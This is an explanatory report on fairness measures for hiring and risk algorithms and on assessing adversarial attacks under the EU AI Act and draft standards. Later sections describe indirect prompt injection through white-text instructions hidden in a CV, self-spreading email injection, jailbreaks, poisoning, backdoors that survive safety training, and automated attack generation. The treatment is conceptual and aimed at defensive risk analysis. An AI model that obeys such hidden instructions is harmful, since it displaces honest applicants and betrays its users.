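If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the groups have the same base rate p, and so the same p/(1 − p), or if the program never shortlists an unqualified person.

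Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a technical certificate, which 50 of the men and 20 of the women have.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Share shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

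The program satisfies equal opportunity and equal predictive value but fails equalised odds and demographic parity. The provider could equalise the false positive rates by raising the women's rate to 20%, which means shortlisting 16 unqualified women instead of 4, but then only half the women on the list would be qualified. The provider could instead lower the men's rate to 5%, but keeping the predictive value at 80% would then mean leaving 80% of the qualified men off the list.

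Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is *calibration within groups*, which requires, for example, that 70% of the women given a 70% chance are true cases, and likewise for the men. The other two conditions are that true cases get the same average score in both groups, and that non-cases do too. A system can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts every case perfectly. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human experts.

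A requirement that demands all four measures at once is therefore usually impossible to meet. An honest provider would have to say so, but a less honest one could pass the test in useless or misleading ways. For example, a program that rejects everybody has the same error rates in both groups and no predictive value to compare. A provider could also remove the conflict by testing on a sample in which equal shares of women and men are qualified, even though the people who apply will differ. The requirement therefore has to specify both the measure and the mix of applicants in the test data.

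### COMPAS: one system, two verdicts

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score had the same predictive value for both groups.

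Both were right. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 3,696 of them black and 2,454 white, and found reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. If COMPAS had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

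COMPAS fails if the requirement is that one group's false positive rate be at most 1.25 times the other's, but passes if the requirement is that the predictive values be about equal. Because a false positive can send a defendant to prison for months, the risk analysis supports the first requirement, and COMPAS should fail. To meet that requirement, its maker would have to accept unequal predictive values or unequal false negative rates, or build a much more accurate program.

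The base rates are also questionable because such studies usually count new arrests, not new crimes. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% and some of the apparent accuracy reflect policing.

### Replies to the impossibility result

The most practical reply is that nobody needs exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) lets predictive values and both error rates differ slightly between groups and counts, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations that remain possible. It finds 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. At five points, many combinations remain as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

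In the certificate example, the base rates differ by 30 points, but a better program could still meet a five-point tolerance. For example, its predictive values could be 90% for men and 85% for women, with false negative rates of 25% and 20%. The identity then gives false positive rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, so all three gaps are within five points.

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real data sets on exams, loans, health and employment, which they divided into 16 prediction tasks. For many tasks, they found selections of any size that kept all three measures close. For a German exam in Ukraine, they found none of any size. The base rate was 27% for rural students and 8.6% for urban students, which makes p/(1 − p) almost four times as high for rural students, about the same ratio as in the certificate example. They also found none for a Ukrainian-language exam when they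 compared girls and boys, although the base rates differed by only 6.4 percentage points. Fair selections were generally easier to find when base rates were near 50%, and both rates for this exam were about 10% or lower.

The program in these experiments was given people's true outcomes before it selected them. The results therefore prove that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from an application form. The main difficulty in hiring is that nobody knows in advance who is qualified. Comparing more groups also makes fairness harder to achieve. Bell and colleagues prove that base rates differ at least as much between subgroups, such as minority women and majority men, as between the larger groups.

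A second reply is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the proofs treat people's behaviour as fixed, although a decision rule can influence it. For example, if an employer announced that it would pay for women's training, more women might get the certificate, and the conflict between fairness measures would shrink. This approach is attractive as policy but of little use to a provider that has to pass a test soon.

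Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out*, weaken one of the conditions by replacing calibration with *spanning*, which requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest forecasts for its members. If 20% of the women are qualified, forecasts for them that range from 5% to 60% satisfy this condition even if they are badly wrong. Spanning is therefore probably too weak to protect anyone who relies on the scores.

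Some philosophers doubt that unequal error rates are unfair. Brian Hedden imagines a forecaster who knows the bias of each person's coin and predicts heads for every coin that favours heads. Suppose that in one room half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, while in another room half land heads 60% of the time and half 40%. On average the forecaster misses 10% of the heads in the first room and 40% in the second, yet has treated nobody unfairly. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is that each of these forecasts uses information about only one person's coin, whereas most machine-learning systems judge people by data about others who resemble them. The example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but a provider can't assume that its own are fair.

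The most sceptical authors object to starting the debate with fairness measures. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) recommends looking at the social conditions that make base rates unequal, and at whether an algorithm is the right response to them. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". A low false negative rate helps no one if the recruiter ignores the shortlist, which is a reason to measure the recruiter's decisions as well as the algorithm's results. A provider that measured neither would find even fewer of the harms than one that measured only the algorithm.

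*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because groups can always differ in some respect that none of the criteria covers. A performance requirement can therefore only control the harms that the risk analysis has identified. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) is more directly useful for setting limits, because it derives minimum gaps in error rates between groups with different base rates, under certain assumptions about the scores. A provider whose scores fit those assumptions cannot meet a limit below the minimum.

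### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit on a fairness measure comes from American employment law. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in force since 1978, compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below four-fifths, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of *adverse impact*, the disadvantage with which a claim of indirect discrimination starts. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is

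0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70,

which is below 0.80. With 40 women the employer would just pass.

The rule is a relaxed, one-sided version of demographic parity, and it doesn't account for qualifications. The certificate program selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.40, even though it finds qualified women and men equally well. This doesn't make the program unlawful, because the employer may show that the selection procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. That should be easy if nobody can do the job without the certificate.

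Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer picks 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.80. If it picks 50,000 of 100,000 men and 42,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance could hardly explain a gap of 8,000 people.

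The guidelines also lack the force of law. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, as it acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan. Courts may find the four-fifths rule helpful but don't have to follow it.

A ratio can be better than a difference when rates are low, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) prefers ratios because they remain meaningful for rare events. In the improved certificate program above, false positive rates of 8.3% and 3.5% met the five-point tolerance, although one is more than twice the other. But a ratio depends on which outcome is counted. If a program accepts 99% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of acceptances is 0.81 and passes, but the same program rejects 20% of women and 1% of men, a ratio of 20 to 1.

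A provider could combine a limit based on the main harm with the four-fifths rule as an alarm:

> The false negative rates for qualified women and qualified men differ by at most two percentage points. If either sex's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's, the provider removes the cause or justifies it for the type of job. The test data contain qualified and unqualified women and men in the same proportions as the applicants.

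The certificate program meets the requirement in the first sentence, with a gap of zero. The second sentence requires the provider to explain the ratio of 0.40, and the explanation is the need for the certificate. A program that missed 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men would fail, even if it selected enough unqualified women to equalize its selection rates.

### American law in late 2026

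The US government is challenging *disparate impact*, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule and the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The theory goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

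On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unlawful. In its view, people who sue must show that the employer's practice itself caused the disparity and identify an available alternative that has less impact and serves the employer equally well. It objects mainly that liability for unequal results, regardless of intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race.

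The method that Hardt and colleagues propose shows how this could happen. It adjusts a finished model by giving each group its own cut-off, so an employer might shortlist women from 60 points and men from 65. That narrows the gap but treats applicants differently because of their sex, and in Europe too it would risk counting as direct discrimination. An employer that fears the four-fifths rule can instead look for a selection method with less impact on one group, or show that its current one is necessary. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact on this ground, arguing that the law tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires, and that it is one of the few existing protections against automated rejection that nobody can explain.

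The opinion has limited effect so far because it binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and is neither a judgment nor a change in the law. Applicants can still sue employers under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review notes that the government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies that use the guidelines could keep their own interpretation. An employer that drops its four-fifths check would therefore save little and could still lose a private lawsuit.

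State and city rules on AI in employment differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so they can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.40 if they publish the figure.

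Even the duty to publish is poorly enforced. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

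In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. The Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems every year. The new law drops both duties (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Colorado's general ban on discrimination in employment still applies, but the new law does not require companies to look for discrimination before someone complains.

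### What the European drafts offer

Europe has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for AI. The draft standard prEN 18283 is meant to define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

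ISO/IEC TS 12791, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2024, already covers the treatment of unwanted bias in systems that sort people or predict a number for them. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, point out that it is a technical specification, not a standard. A provider that follows it therefore gets no presumption that its system complies with the AI Act. Davis and Schmidt also find that it avoids the contested question of what bias is. They warn that the coming standards may be either too vague to guide providers or too rigid for the many uses of AI, though they think there is still time to prevent this.

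Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for having no quantifiable fairness metrics. They propose a public platform where companies would report their results every year, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. They define equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates, but within any group these two rates always add up to 100%, so the second condition adds nothing. A standard would have to be more precise, because a company using this definition could report equalised odds without checking its false positives.

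The platform would also let the company choose the measure, which encourages the selective reporting that the risk analysis is supposed to prevent. More figures would still improve on current practice. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis by a different author with the same surname, used public hiring data to test eight tools that build machine-learning models automatically, four with a graphical interface and four for programmers. Very few had a dashboard of fairness measures by group. An HR department could build a ranking program with a tool that lacks one and never see that the program overlooks more qualified women than qualified men.

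The lack of a single threshold is easier to defend than the lack of any method for setting one. A two-point gap in false negative rates may be reasonable for office jobs but too large for a cancer test, and a threshold ratio of 0.80 would rule out the certificate program without good reason. But a standard could require providers to name the harm, choose the measure that tracks it, fix a limit before testing and publish the results on the other measures. An assessor could check each step without a universal number, and a provider whose program fails one measure could no longer switch to another unnoticed.

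## Why deliberate attack does not fit the usual definition of risk

Limits on error rates, and on the gaps between groups, are set on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause the errors. But an applicant who badly wants an interview could add a sentence to her CV, in white letters on a white background so that a recruiter can't see it, telling the ranking program to put her first. If the program follows that instruction, a better applicant loses a place on the shortlist, and tests on ordinary applications would not have revealed the weakness.

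### Attack, accident and misuse

An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system do something its provider and deployer don't want, or to extract information from it that they want to keep secret. The system can also go wrong without an attacker.

| What happens | Who wants the error? | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The program misreads a blurred scan | Nobody | Article 15(4) |
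| It ranks a former monk last because the training data contained no career like his | Nobody | Article 15(4) |
| An employer uses it to rank lorry drivers, against the instructions | Nobody, though the user chose to ignore the instructions | Article 9, as foreseeable misuse |
| An applicant hides an instruction in her CV | The applicant | Article 15(5) |

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) write in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15(4) deals with unintentional causes and Article 15(5) with deliberate ones. They call the split artificial because the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act counts both as cyberthreats.

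A system's own user can also attack it. For example, a recruiter might use prompts to get past a hiring assistant's refusal to filter applicants by age (a *jailbreak*). Article 15(5) mentions only "unauthorised third parties", and a recruiter whose employer bought the system is arguably not one. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. The provider has to consider the recruiter's attack either way, since foreseeable misuse can be intentional under the text of prEN 18228 published by iTeh Standards.

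The border between attack and honest behaviour is also unclear. An applicant who has heard that the program favours the word "led", and truthfully writes that she led a team, is only tailoring her application, as applicants have always done for recruiters. The provider should write down what it counts as an attack, because the number of attacks it reports depends on that definition.

### Where attacks act

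The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the most detailed vocabulary for attacks in its taxonomy AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A risk analysis can start from the places where an attacker can reach the system.

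In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is often too small for people to notice. Such changes have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker tampers with the training data or with a ready-made component. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Poisoned data can plant a *backdoor*, so that the model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern or phrase. The provider's test data will almost certainly lack it, so the measured error rate looks normal. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, backdoors persisted even after developers gave the model additional safety training.

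The trick with the white letters is an *indirect prompt injection*. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so anyone who controls a document can insert instructions for the model. The victim is often the user. An attacker could send an email instructing the assistant that reads it to send similar emails to all the user's contacts, whose assistants would then do the same.

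An attacker can also send many queries and use the answers to build a copy that performs about as well as the original model (*model extraction*) or to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (*membership inference*). The system may answer every query correctly, so these attacks don't show up in any error rate. A copy also lets the attacker look for weaknesses without the provider seeing the failed attempts.

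A provider that relies on someone else's list of attacks can miss an entire class of them. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk assessment guideline, lists evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks (its term for extraction), but not prompt injection. The omission is understandable in a document mostly about image recognition, but a provider of a program that reads CVs would, if it used this list, overlook instructions hidden in white letters.

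### What an attacker does to the probability

A risk estimate needs a probability. Pai's estimate for the airport braking system calculates the probability of failure by adding up Pr(x), the chance that input x comes next, over all the inputs that the model gets wrong. With random failures, Pr(x) depends on things like the weather, which do not depend on the model's weaknesses. An attacker, however, looks for an input that the model gets wrong and submits it. Pr(x) for that input becomes 1, and so does the probability of failure, however small it was before.

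Suppose a system fails on one input in a million and handles 10,000 inputs a day. By chance it fails about once in 100 days, which may well be negligible. An attacker who submits ten random inputs a second gets through a million in 28 hours, with a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. After 83 hours the chance is 95%. Once the attacker finds an input that causes a failure, they can repeat it and make the system fail every time.

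Few attackers would guess at random. If the system returns a score, they can change an input step by step and keep the changes that move the score in the direction they want, so they learn even from failed attempts. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which changes to make.

Combining safeguards also helps less against an attacker than against chance failures. If a model and a filter each miss 1 harmful input in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in a million. But an attacker can search for inputs that pass both, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can design attacks against a system of several models.

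A low error rate is therefore almost no guide to failure under attack, although it does slow down an attacker who guesses at random and has few tries. At 100 tries a day per account, a million tries would take 27 years with one account and 10 days with 1,000. The outcome depends on the number of tries, which a test on ordinary inputs does not measure.

Reducing the error rate won't close the gap either, unless it reaches zero for every possible input. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any nonzero probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, and a defence can still make the search long and expensive.

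Some guidance leaves out the likelihood of an attack. The European Defence Agency describes the damage, metrics and mitigation for each type of attack but gives no likelihood, although its introduction calls for risk levels that take both likelihood and severity into account. Its entry on hardware failures gives no likelihood either, so the agency probably didn't omit it because of a considered view about attackers. Without it, a reader can't tell from these entries whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

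### Counting attacks

A defender of the usual definition can reply that attacks have a frequency, as burglaries do. Suppose employers run 200,000 applications a year through the ranking program, 1 in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and 5% of these instructions work. That makes 200 attempts and 10 successes a year, and the provider can compare this residual risk with its acceptance criterion. Pai's proposed allowance for disturbed images works the same way.

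Counting past attacks is a reasonable method when attacks are frequent, individually minor and easy to recognise afterwards. Even then, the provider counts only the attempts that somebody noticed, and the successful ones are the hardest to notice. For a rare and serious attack, such as a foreign government poisoning the training data of a medical system, there may be no past cases to count.

The estimate is no longer valid once attackers change their behaviour. If a popular video explains the white letters and 1 applicant in 50 tries them, attempts rise to 4,000 and successes to 200, even though the program has not changed. The number of successes would probably be higher, because people copy the wording that works. A better defence can also change the frequency of attacks, by discouraging some attackers and sending others to a competitor's product.

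### Fixing the attacker in advance

The provider can avoid estimating the frequency by asking how the system holds up if a particular attacker does come. It writes a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and requires the system to resist that attacker. For the ranking program it might run like this:

> The attacker is an applicant who wants an interview. She controls only her own application and can submit five versions of it. She learns only whether the employer invites her. She knows which program the employer uses but has no access to the model.

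This is close to a *black-box* attack, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings. *Grey-box* attacks lie in between. An attacker might know the model's architecture, for example, but not its parameters.

A threat model makes a testable requirement possible, because testers can play the applicant and count how often they succeed. The residual risk is that the applicant may still succeed sometimes, or that someone the requirement doesn't cover may attack, such as an employee of the provider who tampers with the training data. The provider still has to estimate frequency roughly when it chooses which attackers to include, because it has to judge whether each kind is likely to attack.

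A threat model is no longer valid once one of its assumptions becomes false. If someone leaks the AI model or extracts a good copy, the applicant's black-box attack can become a white-box one. The assumption may even be false from the start, since attacks developed on a freely available model can also work on a closed one. A provider can guard against this by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. The system may then fail against an attack that no real applicant could carry out, but the provider no longer has to rely on secrecy.

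Specifying the threat model belongs in the analysis, because writing down what an attacker can do doesn't stop the attacker. The European Defence Agency instead lists this step among its mitigations.

### Rating the effort

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, evaluators rate the effort an attack takes by giving points for five factors. The total is the *attack potential* an attacker needs. The points below are for an invented attack on the ranking program and follow the scheme's 2017 evaluation methodology.

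| Factor | When an expert first works it out | After somebody publishes a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months: 7 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 1 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points needs only *basic* attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 requires *enhanced-basic* potential, 14 to 19 *moderate*, 20 to 24 *high*, and 25 or more beyond high. If the easiest attack that evaluators can find scores 14, the product resists enhanced-basic attackers but not moderate ones. In this scheme, *residual vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, a concept close to residual risk but without a probability.

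This approach suits AI systems fairly well, because nobody can promise that no successful attack exists. Vassilev and colleagues defend pre-release testing on similar grounds. It can close off many routes and make an attack harder than would-be attackers can manage or are willing to attempt.

But the provider still has to decide who would make the effort. Two months of an expert's time is too much for one interview, but perhaps not for a company that sells guaranteed interviews to 10,000 customers. The rating also covers only the attacks that evaluators thought of, and it is out of date as soon as an attack becomes easier. In the example, the same attack drops from 14 points to 1 when somebody publishes a tool, although the program hasn't changed.

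### Article 15(5) and prEN 18282

In the text published by the European Commission, Article 15(5) requires technical solutions against outside attackers to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks through poisoned data or components, manipulated inputs, breaches of confidentiality or "model flaws".

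The Act doesn't require complete resistance to attacks. Nolte and colleagues argue that it couldn't, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. They also compare the wording with Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and conclude that the duty concerning attacks is slightly weaker. They suggest that a provider has more control over its own errors than over outsiders. This difference in wording may matter little where a successful attack could kill someone, because an appropriate defence against such a risk would have to be strong.

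Article 15(5) requires defences to match the risks, so the provider has to estimate the risk before choosing them. The article doesn't specify whether to base that estimate on the frequency of attacks, a threat model or a rating of the effort an attack requires.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* presents the draft standard prEN 18282 of May 2026, which is meant to fill in the detail. The draft keeps the usual definition, describing a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident, but it allows the probability to be subjective or purely qualitative. A provider could therefore satisfy the definition by writing "unlikely" next to an attack, so the reasons for that rating matter more than the rating.

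Under the draft, providers work through the circumstances of use, the system's vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks, and then measures and tests. A clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge brings the draft close to the threat-model approach. One of its principles is that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Another is that providers may use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in the technical documentation.

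According to its scope clause, the document provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria for tests shares a single page with several others, so it probably has no detailed table of limits.

Three details could cause trouble in practice:

- A note links cybersecurity risk to harm "to an organization", whereas prEN 18228 deals with harm to people. The white letters cost the employer little, but the displaced applicant loses an interview. A provider that copies its cybersecurity ratings into the main risk analysis could underrate such harms.
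- Nolte and colleagues complained that nobody knows what "model flaws" are. The draft defines them as weaknesses in a model that somebody exploits, but a note adds that they exist independently of attacks. It is therefore unclear whether an unexploited weakness counts.
- The draft covers only vulnerabilities specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues suggest a test: a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear once a system with hand-written rules replaced the model. A program that merely counts keywords would ignore a hidden instruction, so that weakness is specific to AI. Hidden keywords would fool both programs, so that one isn't, and the provider would have to deal with it under other standards.

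*Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards institute DIN, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, almost eleven months before the high-risk rules start to apply to programs that rank applicants.

### When attacks become cheaper

AI now does part of the work of finding weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method in which one model writes attacks on another and a third judges whether they worked, so no person has to refine the attempts. The attacker needs only ordinary access to each model. Attackers can also search for a piece of text that works regardless of the rest of the request, so they no longer need a new attack for every purpose. In the terms of the Common Criteria, these methods reduce the time and expertise an attack requires.

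A fall in the cost of an attack can change the risk abruptly. Suppose an attack costs €20,000 in expert labour and brings the attacker €5,000. The provider reasonably accepts the risk, since almost nobody would attempt it. If software cuts the cost to €6,000, the attack still loses money and the risk changes little. At €4,000, it becomes profitable for everyone in the same position. A provider that monitors only the number of incidents would have no warning before the cost fell below €5,000.

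Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first. This works well for ordinary software, where a correction usually removes the fault, but less well for a trained model, because further training often only makes an unwanted behaviour rarer. The provider then has to show that the remaining attacks still cost attackers more than they gain, and that calculation goes out of date too.

A provider that accepts a risk of attack should therefore record the assumptions behind that decision and set a date to review it. For the ranking program, the provider might reopen the decision if somebody publishes a working attack, if a copy of the model leaks, or if an attack that once took testers two months takes them a day with current tools. Article 9's duty to keep the risk analysis up to date supports this. But a program sold before the high-risk rules apply comes under them only if its design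 changes significantly, so the rules would not start to apply just because an attack became easier.

A provider can rely less on such forecasts by assuming that an attack will succeed and limiting the damage it can do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this for systems that read untrusted material. The probability is then set at 1, so the provider can reduce only the severity. A hidden instruction can do limited damage through a program that only sorts CVs, especially if a recruiter reads the shortlist. If the deployer later lets the same program send emails and open personnel files, the severity rises and the provider's earlier judgement no longer holds.

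## Measuring resistance to attack and setting limits

The threat model for the ranking program describes an applicant who controls only her own application and can submit five versions of it. Before testers can simulate her attacks, the provider has to decide what counts as a successful attack and how many successes are too many.

The right measure depends on what the attacker can alter. The size of a change to an image can be measured, so a provider can require a system to withstand every change up to a certain size. Changes to text have no comparable scale, because one added word can reverse an instruction that a whole added page might leave unchanged. Testers therefore count how many attempted attacks succeed against programs that read text.

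### Accuracy under the worst small change

The network that looks for no-entry signs works on pictures from an aircraft's camera. A computer stores each picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. Researchers often measure the size of a change to a picture by squaring the change in each number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This is the ordinary formula for distance, applied to thousands of numbers instead of two or three.

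*Worst-case accuracy* (researchers usually say "robust accuracy") is the share of test pictures that the network gets right under every change up to a stated size ε:

worst-case accuracy = share of pictures x for which the network is right about x + δ, for every change δ of size ε or less.

A picture counts as a failure if even one of these changes fools the network. This standard is appropriate because an attacker will look for that one change.

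Nobody can try every change, so testers use software that searches for a damaging one. Any damaging change it finds proves that the network can fail, but a better search might find changes it missed. Suppose the network recognises 950 of 1,000 signs in the original pictures, and the software finds a damaging change for 300 of those 950. The worst-case accuracy is then at most 65%. Weaker software would find fewer damaging changes, so a provider that chooses its own test could get a better score by using it. The requirement should therefore name the search methods and how long they must run.

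### The certified radius

A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the system's answer for a particular picture. One method that works for large networks is *randomised smoothing*:

1. The software makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The network classifies every copy.
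3. The system gives the answer that the network gave most often.

Let p₁ be the probability that the network puts a noisy copy in the winning class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

R = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result of the vote. R is the *certified radius*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

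R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because altering the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new copies largely overlap, so the votes can't change much. At worst, a change of size d lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). For d = 0.5, the winner's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.61 and the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to 0.39, so the winner stays the same. At d = 0.64, both reach 0.5 and the guarantee no longer holds.

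More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because the network recognises noisier copies less reliably. If doubling the noise to 1 lowered the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

A requirement can set a minimum *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a search for damaging changes gives an upper bound. If 480 of the 1,000 signs have a certificate, and the testers ran their search on the same smoothed system, the true worst-case accuracy is between 48% and the 65% found by the search.

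### What a certificate does not cover

A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a picture of 224 by 224 points in three colours, which consists of 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each number by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker that covers 1,000 points and changes each of their colour values by 0.3 has a size of 16.4, more than 25 times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't protect against a sticker on the sign, which is probably the easiest attack at an airport. It doesn't cover a slightly rotated sign either, since rotation changes many of the numbers at once.

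The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the network mistakes a muddy sign for a billboard in 90% of the noisy copies, the wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.64. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the system may give the attacker's preferred answer just as consistently.

Certificates for test pictures don't cover the pictures the system processes later. The software can calculate a radius for each new picture, but this takes a lot of computing. The braking system has about 1.2 seconds for its 12 pictures, so with 1,000 noisy copies of each it would have to classify about 10,000 copies a second. Each certificate also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample of copies.

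Certificates are most useful where an attacker can make only faint changes, for instance to image files that somebody will look at later. For the braking system, the provider would learn more by putting stickers on real signs and counting the signs the network misses.

### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

For a program that reads text, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*. It can mean the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, or the share of attackers who achieve it at least once in a stated number of attempts. The two can be far apart. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

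1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
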